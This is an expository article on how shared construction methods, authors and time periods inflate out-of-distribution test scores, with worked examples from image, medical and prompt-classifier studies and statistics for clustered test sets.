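# Train-test independence in out-of-distribution evaluation: construction method, authorship and time

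## What an out-of-distribution score is meant to show

Out-of-distribution (OOD) evaluation tests a machine learning model on data that differ from its training data but pose the same task. Researchers use it to find out whether a model can do the task in general or only on data like its training data. A high score is evidence of general ability only if nothing apart from the task predicts the answers in both datasets. A template, writer, text-generating model or time period shared by both datasets can break this condition, which raises the score for reasons unrelated to the task.

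### Training sets, test sets and the random split

A model learns from a training set, a collection of items that each pair an input with the right answer, or label. The input might be a chest X-ray and the label "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". To test the model, developers run it on a test set of items they kept out of training. They usually create both sets by dividing one collection at random. Both sets are then samples from the same distribution, meaning the range of items a source can produce and how often it produces each. This arrangement is called IID, for "independently and identically distributed".

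The random split has a sound mathematical basis. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) explains that if the test set is large and the model does not depend on it, the test error is close to the error on the whole distribution. A model that only memorised its training items will fail. But the guarantee covers only the distribution that the data came from, including any accidental patterns in how it was collected. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, point out that every correlation present in training reappears, with the same characteristics, in an IID test. They see this as the design's merit, because it makes the score a fair estimate of performance on more data from the same source. For the same reason, the score cannot show whether a model has learned the task or only patterns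 specific to that source.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* to show that IID testing, however extensive, cannot show which rule a network uses. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: the shape of the object, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and the location. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than random guessing when location no longer indicated the shape.

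A shortcut is a rule that succeeds on IID data and fails elsewhere. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formally defines it as a rule that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. A learner that favours simple rules can therefore settle on the shortcut, with no training error to correct it. A larger sample from the same source does not reliably help, because the coincidence that made the shortcut work is usually still present.

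### The four parts of an item

People who report a high OOD score typically assume that the model has found a good solution and does not rely on spurious features, as Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* Whether they are entitled to the assumption depends on how the test data differ from the training data. Four parts describe any item well enough to ask:

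- Task content is what the item asks and what makes its label correct. For a classifier of harmful requests, it is what the request seeks and whether granting it would do harm.
- Construction method is the procedure that produced the item and its label: source texts, templates, prompts, generating model, filters, grader.
- Author is the person, group or model that wrote the item.
- Time is when the author wrote it, and the period it describes if that is different.

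An item's provenance consists of its construction method, author and time. These can overlap. For example, a language model that writes test items is both their author and part of the construction method, so replacing the model changes both.

An OOD test should share task content with the training data and as little as possible of the other three parts. (It should not share individual items either, but that is a separate fault, called contamination.) A model can infer the answer from any part of the provenance. Sculley and colleagues describe a competition on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, in which entrants had to find artificial signals in radio telescope recordings. The organisers matched the averages and standard deviations of the synthetic signals to the background, but their code computed the signals in 16-bit numbers and the background in 32-bit numbers, and the tiny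 difference that remained was enough to separate the classes. The organisers had also processed the files in order of class label without resetting the timestamps, so entrants could predict labels from the file dates. Splitting this data at random would leave both faults in the training and test sets.

Whoever makes the claim decides where task content ends. A Spanish test set is fair to a classifier trained on English requests if the claim is about requests in any language, but irrelevant if the claim is about English. Geirhos and colleagues ask that an OOD test have a clear shift and a well-defined intended solution, which rules out testing a photograph classifier on white noise. They also ask that most current models struggle with it. This last requirement suits research on unsolved problems better than checking a claim, since a test that models pass can still be independent of the training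 data.

### Two senses of "independent"

The word "independent" is confusing here because it has two meanings in this literature. Items are independent when the choice of one does not affect the choice of another, which lets a statistician put a margin of error on the score. Sets are independent when they share no provenance. A random split gives independent items, at least when the source has no clusters, but it can never give independent sets. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) uses the word both ways within a few lines, for a sample held out from the available data and for a dataset that some studies add as a further check.

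*How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) uses the second meaning when it warns about photographs taken outdoors on one sunny day and then divided into training and test sets. The test set is not independent because both sets share the same weather. It is also not independent if the same piece of equipment produced both sets, since a model can overlearn the equipment's characteristics and the test set will not reveal it.

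Medicine calls the two kinds of check internal and external validation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defines internal validation as testing on the patient population that the model came from, for instance with a train-test split. External validation uses new patients, usually from another place or a later time. Studies often omit external validation. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies, found 136 with no clearly identifiable holdout or external test. Seventeen reported validation at another institution or location, four used an independent external cohort, and none tested on a distinct later period.

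A test set can be independent of the training set even when its items are not independent of each other. For example, a thousand test prompts built from five new templates may have nothing in common with the training data and still amount to little more than five observations.

### Shared cues and inflation

A shared cue is a feature that is not part of the task but predicts the label in both training and test data. Inflation is the part of a test score that would disappear if the training and test data shared only the task and the test were equally difficult.

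Suppose a classifier sorts requests into harmful and harmless. It has learned a real rule about content that is right 70% of the time. In addition, 80% of the training items came from templates, with one stock opening for harmful requests and another for harmless ones, so the opening gives the label perfectly. The classifier follows the opening where there is one and the rule everywhere else. Its score depends on what the test set does with the cue:

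| Test set | Correct through the cue | Correct through the rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue as in training | 80% × 100% = 80% | 20% × 70% = 14% | 94% |
| Cue absent | none | 100% × 70% = 70% | 70% |
| Cue reversed | 80% × 0% = 0% | 20% × 70% = 14% | 14% |

Inflation is 94 − 70 = 24 percentage points. In general, if a share c of the test items carry the cue, the cue points to the right label with probability q, and the rule is right with probability r, the score is cq + (1 − c)r. With a perfect cue (q = 1), the inflation is c(1 − r), so it is largest for the classifiers whose rules are least accurate. A classifier that guesses at random between two labels when there is no cue would score 90% on the first test set in the table and 50% without the cue. From the scores of 94% and 90% alone, a reader would think the two classifiers were nearly equal.

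The 14% score proves that the classifier depends on the cue, but it understates the accuracy of the classifier's rule for identifying harm, which is still 70%. A test in which the cue is present but uninformative (q = 0.5) gives 54%, which is also too low. Only the test without the cue estimates the rule's accuracy, and only if the rule works equally well on items with and without a stock opening.

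Another weakness of reversal is that a developer who knows about it can exploit it. If the developer flips the classifier's response to the opening, it scores 94% on the reversed test without being any better at detecting harm. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports this practice on VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images whose answer frequencies differ between training and test. Most published methods relied on knowledge of how the split was built, and often inverted the label distribution, for example by answering mostly "yes" where the common training answer was "no".

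Colored MNIST, a dataset from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), provides a real example of the pattern in the table. The task is to distinguish handwritten digits 0–4 from digits 5–9. The experimenters flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that no rule based on the digit could exceed 75% accuracy. They then coloured each image red or green to agree with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training, which minimises average error, gave 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test. A model trained and tested on grey images scored 73.5% and 73.0%. Using colour therefore raised accuracy by about 14 points in training and lowered it by about 56 in the test, where colour usually disagreed with the label.

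### Diversity shift and correlation shift

"Out of distribution" covers changes that affect a cue in very different ways. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues separate two of these changes by comparing features that do not determine the label, such as the colour of an aeroplane, across training and test data.

Diversity shift concerns feature values that occur in only the training data or only the test data, such as a new drawing style or a hospital missing from the training data. It equals half the total probability of these values, summed over the two datasets. Correlation shift concerns feature values that occur in both datasets but go with different labels. Ye and colleagues measure it by taking the difference between training and test in the probability of each label given the feature value, weighting it so that rare values count for little, and halving the total. Both quantities run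 from 0 to 1.

Correlation shift exposes a shared cue because the cue is still present but now leads to wrong answers. Diversity shift exposes it only if the cue disappears, as in the middle row of the table. New topics, vocabulary and users can all count as diversity shift and make a test set look very unlike the training data, but if the stock openings still predict the label, the classifier keeps its inflated 94%.

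The benchmark scores of Ye and colleagues are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Ordinary training reached 94.7% on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals, where diversity shift dominates. It reached 29.9% on Colored MNIST, higher than the 17.1% above, perhaps because Ye and colleagues used test-environment data to help select models. But the two datasets differ in many ways besides the type of shift. Ordinary training also reached only 42.6% on Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from different camera sites, which is another case of diversity shift. Diversity shift can therefore be difficult for a model even when the score reveals little about a particular cue.

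*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable related to both the label and some of the features. That variable is often the source of the data. For example, the hospital where an X-ray is taken affects the image, and disease rates differ between hospitals.

### AUC, probes and measured cases

Many results in this field are AUC values. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Unlike accuracy, it does not require a cut-off. A classifier can still get a high AUC by relying on cues that the training and test sets share.

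Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a random positive probably came from Mount Sinai and a random negative from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network identified the hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of cases at both institutions. Within each hospital, where identifying the hospital doesn't help rank patients, the jointly trained model's AUCs were only 0.805 and 0.733.

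Indiana supplied only 39 positive images, and its patients differed in other ways, so not all of the 0.116 gap is inflation. Zech and colleagues found stronger evidence of inflation in a controlled experiment, using training cohorts that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the internal and Indiana results agreed. A tenfold difference in rates raised the internal score without a matching gain in Indiana.

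Van Calster and colleagues cite a similar case, a network for detecting hip fractures that had an AUC of 0.78 on a random split. When the researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients of similar age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. Matching on scanner and hospital procedure as well brought it to 0.52, almost chance. Whether the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 means the first score was inflated depends on the task. Age is legitimate evidence for a system that estimates a patient's risk but a spurious cue for one meant to detect the fracture itself, while the scanner model is a spurious cue for both.

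The same problem arises with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes, and safety researchers now train probes to detect deception or harmful requests. A high score shows that something in the activations separates the two classes in the test data. This may be the property of interest or a cue that accompanies it.

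Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a prompt set designed to include alarming words in both safe prompts ("How can I kill a Python process?") and unsafe ones. On held-out prompt types from that set, the probes beat a classifier given only the text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC. On 2,474 prompts from two other benchmarks, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts in those benchmarks that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

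One independent test cannot replace another, because a model can appear to generalise strongly on one and score near chance on another. Boglioni and colleagues trained OPT 30B, an open language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 128 examples from the SNLI dataset. The same checkpoints scored 86.0% on MNLI, 58.8% on HANS and 49.7% on PAWS, three other datasets for the task, where chance is 50%.

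## Planning which sources to hold out and counting what is left

Developers mostly determine how independent a test set is from the training data before they train a model. They have to find out where each item came from, choose which sources to keep out of training, and check that enough test items remain to support a conclusion.

### The provenance record

The first step is to write down the provenance of every item, with a separate field for each thing that two items could have in common. Eight fields cover most text datasets:

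| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Seed text | The article, question or earlier item from which someone made this one |
| Template | The fixed wording around the seed, if there is any |
| Generating model and prompt | The exact model version and the full prompt |
| Writer | The person who wrote or edited the item (a code number is enough) |
| Labeller | The person or model that decided the right answer |
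| Grader | The person, model or program that scores a model's response |
| Date of writing | When the writer or model produced the text |
| Date of publication | When the text became available to anyone collecting training data |

Shared seed text is easy to overlook. Rotated MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits rotated to six angles, tests whether a model trained on some angles can read digits at another. The usual version makes every angle from the same 1,000 digits, an overlap that a record of the angle alone would not show. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) regarded this reuse as leaking test data and gave each angle its own digits in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*.

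The next step is to count the items for every pair of values from different fields, to find fields that coincide. Suppose one language model wrote all the items from 2024 and another wrote all those from 2025. Holding out the newer model also holds out the later year, so the test is independent in both respects, but a drop in the score could come from either. Only new items, such as ones the older model writes in 2025, can separate the two.

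A field that coincides with the label is a worse problem. If volunteers wrote all the harmful requests and a language model wrote all the harmless ones, the type of author reveals the label. Holding out some volunteers does not help, because the remaining volunteers still differ from the language model in the same way. The developers also need harmless requests from volunteers and harmful ones from the language model.

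Overlaps can also form chains. If item A shares a seed with item B, and B shares a template with item C, all three must go on the same side of the split. In a dataset with heavily reused material, one chain may include nearly every item, and the developers then have to decide which overlap to tolerate.

### Choosing the group to hold out

News articles show why the group matters. Suppose ten newspapers report each event in nearly the same words, and a developer randomly assigns 20% of the articles to the test set. A test article has no counterpart in the training data only if the other nine reports of its event are also in the test set, which has a probability of 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The model can therefore do well on the test by memorizing events, even if it does poorly on new ones. Deleting exact copies does not solve the problem, because journalists reword each other's reports.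 The developer has to treat each event as a group and put all its articles on the same side of the split.

The right group depends on what will be new when people use the model. WILDS, a collection of ten datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), splits its data on this basis. Ecologists install cameras in new places, so the wildlife test uses photographs from cameras not used in training. The tissue test uses a new hospital, and the code completion test uses new software repositories. For a dataset of online comments, Koh and colleagues kept all comments on the same news article in the same split.

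Some of their results appear below. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

| Group held out | Measure | Familiar groups | New groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife camera | F1, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Laboratory batch of cell images | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Country (wheat fields) | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
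| Software repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

For cameras, hospitals and repositories, the "familiar" score comes from unused items in the training groups. For batches and countries, it comes from a second model whose training data included some of the test groups.

Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell substantially, so these drops are not typical of all group hold-outs. They found only modest drops on several other splits of Amazon and Yelp reviews, by product category, user or time, and left those splits out. The hospital result also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Ye and colleagues reported 94.7% on tissue images from the same collection.

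### Leave-one-group-out

With hundreds of cameras, a developer can hold out several dozen and still have plenty for training. With only four or five groups, the result depends heavily on which one the developer picks, so the usual solution is to hold out each in turn. If the groups are D₁ to D_K, then for each k from 1 to K:

Trainₖ = all Dᵢ with i ≠ k  Testₖ = Dₖ

This takes K training runs and gives K scores, one for each group. When the groups are whole datasets, the procedure is called leave-one-dataset-out (LODO). Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues used it on five facial expression datasets in *Beyond the Fold* (2026). They kept all of the held-out dataset's images, statistics and validation signals out of training. A developer who normalises all the data together, or picks a decision threshold on all of it, breaks this rule even if no held-out item enters the training set.

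The average of the K scores estimates performance on another group of the same general kind, but it can hide a group on which the model fails completely, so it is better to report all K scores.

### The price of holding out several things at once

A test set that shares only the task with the training data needs a new construction method, a new author and a new period, and reserving all three leaves many items unused. Suppose a dataset has 5 construction methods, 4 authors and 3 periods, with equal numbers of items in all 60 combinations. If the developer reserves one method, one author and one period for testing, the training set is limited to the other 4 methods, 3 authors and 2 periods, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations, or 40% of the items. The test set is the one combination of the reserved method, author and period, or 1.7% of the items. The other 35 combinations, 58.3% of the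 items, include both reserved and unreserved sources, so they belong in neither set.

| Held out | Training | Test | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| One method and one author | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| One method, one author and one period | 40% | 1.7% | 58.3% |

If you hold out one value of each field, the training share is the product of (1 − 1/k) over the fields and the test share is the product of 1/k, where k is the number of values in that field.

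The discarded items are still useful as partial tests. In the example, 10% of all items have a new method but a familiar author and period, 13.3% have only a new author, and 20% have only a new period. Scores on these three sets help show which change lowers the model's performance.

Tests that change one factor at a time cannot replace a test in which every factor is new, because the effects do not always add up. Koh and colleagues found that accuracy on satellite images differed between regions of the world only when the images also came from later years than the training data. On Amazon reviews, by contrast, the gap in accuracy between users was about the same whether or not the users were new. Koh and colleagues recommend testing the combination of changes that will occur in practice.

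Real datasets rarely include items for every combination of author and method. If the held-out author never used the held-out method, no test items will be new in both respects, and the developer must either commission some or make a narrower claim.

### Random, heuristic, adversarial and newly collected test sets

Developers who have no provenance record, or only one source, sometimes try to make a test harder by splitting on the content of the items. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, compared three ways of splitting a dataset with a fourth option, new data, on seven language tasks:

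- A random split assigns items by chance.
- Their heuristic split put the longest sentences, about 10% of the data, in the test set.
- Their adversarial split tried to make the two sets as different as possible. It picked an item at random and used its nearest neighbours as the test set, with distances based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move one set of data to turn it into another.
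- The new samples came from similar sources that any user would expect the model to handle, such as a different newspaper or a later date.

For six of the tasks, the table gives the share of a simple baseline's error that the model removed. The baseline was random guessing, except for headlines, where it copied the input sentence.

| Task | Random | Heuristic | Adversarial | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
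| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Word classification (probe) | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words (probe) | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Headline writing | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Emoji prediction | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| News classification | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

The random split gave a better score than the new samples on all seven tasks, including translation quality estimation, where the error was 0.626 on the random split and 0.767 on new samples. Even the adversarial split was too optimistic on four of the seven. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that researchers should collect several independent test sets, and use biased splits only if they cannot. However, the amount by which random splits overestimate performance varies a great deal between tasks. The two probing tasks, which both compared one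 collection of books with another, account for most of the random splits' total squared error.

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied the division of words into meaningful parts (*avocados* into *avocado* and *s*) in 19 languages, ten of them indigenous or endangered. For each language they set aside between 10% and 50% of the words as a "new" test sample. They then divided the remaining words into training and evaluation sets, either at random or adversarially, and asked which evaluation score came closer to the score on the new sample. For their best model, the average F1 scores were:

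| How they drew the new sample | How they split the rest | Evaluation set | New sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | At random | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| At random | Adversarially | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Adversarially | At random | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adversarially | Adversarially | 0.67 | 0.59 |

In the first row, random splitting predicted the new score almost perfectly. But Liu and Dorr took their new samples from the same dataset, because they could not find data from separate domains for these languages. A random evaluation set and a random new sample therefore came from the same distribution, and their scores should agree. Søgaard and colleagues took their new samples from other sources and later dates. When Liu and Dorr made the new sample different from the rest, random splitting overstated its score by 0.15. Søgaard and colleagues reported the same pattern, so the two studies are compatible.

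Liu and Dorr also favour random splits because the resulting models scored higher on the new samples, 0.65 against 0.59 in the adversarial case. The higher scores are a reason to train on varied data, but they have no bearing on whether the evaluation score is accurate. A developer can use a group hold-out to estimate performance and then train the final model on all the data.

The studies disagree about how well random splits rank models. In Liu and Dorr's adversarial samples, the order of the four models matched the evaluation set in 78.7% of cases after random splitting and 75.8% after adversarial splitting. Søgaard and colleagues found that removing a tagger's final layer lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on the new sample, so anyone relying on the random splits would have chosen the wrong tagger. A difference of about three percentage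 points and a single reversal are not enough evidence to settle the disagreement.

An adversarial split can still be too easy because it can only rearrange the items that a dataset already contains. If one team wrote all the items using one set of instructions, both halves of any split share the same writers and instructions.

### Counting independent observations

After choosing the test set, the developer should work out how much evidence it contains. Items by one author tend to succeed or fail together, so a hundred of them tell less than a hundred items by different people. For n items in clusters of m, the effective size is

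n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between the scores of two items in the same cluster. The divisor is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys and which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI evaluation. If r is 0, every item counts in full. If r is 1, each cluster counts as a single item.

Suppose 10 authors write 100 items each and r is 0.1. The effective size is 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 92. For a model with 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error grows from ±2.5 percentage points to ±8.2. More items from the same authors hardly help, but more authors do:

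| Authors | Items per author | Total items | Effective size (r = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With 10 authors and a correlation of 0.1 between items by the same author, the effective size cannot exceed 100, however many items each author writes. Items from the same template are usually more alike than items by the same author, so their correlation may be much higher. If it is 0.5, a thousand prompts from five templates have an effective size of about 10.

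The correlation concerns scores, so it can differ from one model to another on the same test. The formula also assumes clusters of equal size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a method that needs neither an estimate of r nor equal clusters. It starts from the ordinary standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in the average score, and adds a term for pairs of items in the same cluster:

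SE² (clustered) = SE² (ordinary) + (1/n²) × the sum, over all ordered pairs of different items i and j in the same cluster, of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score. When two items in a cluster both score above average or both score below it, the product of their deviations is positive and the error grows. With equal clusters there are n(m − 1) within-cluster pairs, and each adds r times the variance of a single score on average. The total is the ordinary squared error multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r, the same design effect as before.

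The bootstrap is an alternative that estimates the error by drawing many artificial test sets from the real one. For clustered data, each draw must take whole clusters rather than single items, as the Python library *evalci* (2026) does. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a third approach that uses a statistical model in which each cluster has its own level of difficulty. This model gives the same correction as Miller's formula if all clusters are equally correlated internally, but only an approximation if some contain far more redundant questions than others.

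All these methods become unreliable when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, which are too small with fewer. With 11 to 20 clusters, significance tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that standard confidence intervals also fail on small clustered test sets, and proposes a Bayesian model in which each cluster's accuracy varies around an overall accuracy. Most group hold-outs have far fewer than 50 groups. A developer with ten test authors should report one score per author alongside the average, and treat any margin of error as a lower limit.

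The fully new combination in the 60-part example is an extreme case because all its items share one method, one author and one period. There is no way to estimate from these items alone how much scores vary between authors.

### Noise from the choice of folds

A developer who has many small groups, such as individual people, usually assigns them at random to a few folds and holds out one fold at a time. A different assignment gives different scores.

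Hinduja and colleagues measured this effect on BP4D+, a facial expression dataset where the task is to detect twelve muscle movements. They divided the people into three folds in four different ways, never placing one person on both sides of a split, and kept everything else the same. The F1 score for the rarest movement ranged from 0.10 to 0.32. Averaged over the twelve movements, the 95% margin for one fold was ±0.065. The scores varied partly because the folds differed in composition, with one common movement appearing in 60% of the images in some folds and 72% in others.

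They point out that 17 methods published between 2021 and 2026 have average F1 scores between 0.627 and 0.668, a spread smaller than the margin of ±0.065, and argue that much of the ranking is therefore unreliable. This comparison is too severe because the margin applies to the score for one movement on one fold, while a published score averages twelve movements over several folds, which cancels some of the noise. If the errors were all independent, the margin for an average over twelve movements and three folds would be only about ±0.011. The errors are probably not independent, since the same faces supply all twelve movements, so the true margin lies between these two values. Improvements of 0.01 or less are doubtful even by the smaller margin.

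In the same experiment, using five folds instead of three raised the margin for a single fold to ±0.099, because each fold contained fewer people. AUC, which needs no cut-off, varied less than F1, with a margin of ±0.034 on three folds. Holding out whole datasets removes the random assignment, but the result still depends on which datasets exist.

### Choosing a model without using up the test

Developers normally decide how long to train a model, how strongly to apply a technique and other such settings by comparing scores on a validation set, which is separate from both the training and test data. In OOD evaluation it is not obvious where this set should come from. Items from the training sources do not show how the model behaves on new sources, but using items from the test source means choosing settings with information about a source that is supposed to be unseen.

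Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three solutions on seven image datasets. The results for Colored MNIST, averaged over its three environments, show how much the choice of solution can matter. "IRM" is invariant risk minimisation, whose inventors created Colored MNIST for it.

| Source of the validation data | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Unused items from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
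| Each training environment in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM beats ordinary training by almost 12 points if the experimenter tunes both on the test environment, and has no clear advantage otherwise. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider tuning on the test environment valid, but they included it for comparison and limited each technique to 20 evaluations on that environment. They recommend that anyone who proposes a training technique also specify how to select the model and clearly label any result that used test data for selection.

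Reusing a held-out set to choose between models inflates the best score more when the effective size is small. With 92 effective items and 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 4.2 points. If a developer tries 20 equally good models with independent errors and reports the best, its score will be about 7.8 points too high on average. Real models tend to fail on the same items, which reduces this bias but does not eliminate it.

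VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images, gave the whole field one OOD test but no official validation set, and *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* found that almost all methods used the test set for model selection. The designers had grouped the questions by their opening words and answers, then assigned whole groups to training or test, so answers that were common after a given opening in training were rare after it in the test. A program that ignored the image and guessed at random, favouring the rarer training answers, scored 83% on yes/no questions, compared with 73% for the best published method in the comparison. It scored almost zero on questions with neither yes/no nor numerical answers.

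Tuning can produce this trick without anyone intending it. The same study penalized a model during training for answering correctly when given the wrong image. The penalty strength that gave the best overall test score, 55.4%, reduced accuracy on data like the training data to 54.2%. A weaker penalty gave 51.2% on the test and 59.3% on data like the training data. Researchers had missed such losses because they retrained their models on a more balanced dataset before checking ordinary performance. The study recommends checking the same trained model on 8,000 questions held out from its training data.

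Koh and colleagues avoid tuning on the test set by using a third set of groups for validation. In the wildlife dataset, the training, validation and test photographs come from separate sets of cameras. On their datasets, selecting models on new groups worked at least as well as selecting them on groups seen in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that selecting on data from the training environments worked better than holding out each of those environments in turn, perhaps because their datasets had only a few environments, which differed greatly from one another.

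A separate validation group leaves even less data for training. In the example with 60 combinations, reserving a second method, author and period for validation cuts the training share from 40% to 10%. A developer who needs more training data can reserve only a second method, and validate on the items that the training authors made with it in the training periods. This leaves 30% of the items for training and 10% for validation. The validation items share no method, author or period with the test set, but they measure only how well the model handles a new method.

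## Separating training and test data by how they were built

Most construction methods leave traces in the items they produce, and these traces can become cues shared by the training and test data. Researchers have studied this problem in malicious-prompt detectors, lie detectors and question-answering systems.

### How a method leaves marks

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 public datasets to train and test classifiers of malicious prompts. These prompts include requests for harmful content, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and instructions hidden in emails or other material that a model processes for its user. The datasets carry several kinds of marks:

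- Template: every prompt in Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, comes with the same system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).
- Formatting: every item in LLMail, a set of attacks by email, has the form "Subject: ... Body: ...".
- Source text: one of the benign datasets consists of emails from the company Enron, which share its headers and business vocabulary.

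Filters also make a dataset distinctive by removing certain kinds of examples. If developers discard every example that a judge finds ambiguous, the remaining examples are easier to classify than those in deployment.

A mark is a shared cue only if it predicts the label. A template that appears in both malicious and benign prompts does not predict it. But when every item in a dataset is malicious, any mark that identifies the dataset also predicts the label.

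### Datasets that hold only one label

Fomin merged the small Gandalf dataset into Mosscap because both contain attempts to extract a password and use the same system prompt. If the two had stayed separate, a classifier tested on Gandalf's 114 prompts would have been trained on 10,000 others with that system prompt. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts, five only benign ones and six both.

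The single-label datasets hold 61% of the 105,034 prompts, so a classifier could score well without learning anything about harm. Based on the dataset sizes and label shares, a classifier that recognised each prompt's dataset and gave the most common label there would be right about 90% of the time. If it ranked prompts by the share of malicious prompts in their dataset, its AUC would be about 0.97.

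Recognising the dataset is easy. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right for 96.6% of held-out prompts. Guessing evenly among the 18 original datasets would be right 5.6% of the time, and always choosing the largest would be right about 14% of the time. The classifier's inputs were features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a language model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. With the raw activations as inputs, accuracy was 89.1%.

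This result proves that the cue is available, but not that a detector of malicious prompts uses it. Datasets also differ in content that is relevant to the task, so a classifier could identify many Mosscap prompts because they ask for a password. To find out whether a detector depends on having seen a dataset, one has to remove that dataset from training.

### Cross-validation against leave-one-dataset-out

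The detectors in Fomin's main comparison were linear probes on the activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin first tested them by cross-validation, which splits all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each in turn, so every dataset supplies both training and test prompts. The second test was leave-one-dataset-out (LODO), with 17 training runs that each left out a different dataset.

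| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points, more than rounding can explain.) The four models score about the same under cross-validation but differ by up to nine points under LODO. The LODO scores for Gemma and Qwen may be slightly too high, because Fomin chose which layer's activations to use by comparing LODO accuracy.

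Six of the datasets came with official test sets, and on these the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997. An official test set offers no protection here because it has the same source as the training set. Four of the six datasets contain both labels:

| Mixed-label dataset | Malicious | Accuracy, official test set | Accuracy, LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
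| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The first two gaps show that including both labels in a dataset does not make a random split safe. The malicious and benign halves may come from different sources or templates, and the marks these leave would still reveal the label. The gap for deepset means little because its test set has only 116 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about seven points.

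### How much of the gap is inflation

The gap between cross-validation and LODO scores is an imprecise measure of inflation. Removing a dataset from training removes the cues specific to it, but may also remove the only examples of some kind of attack. The classifier may then score lower partly because it was not trained on that kind of attack.

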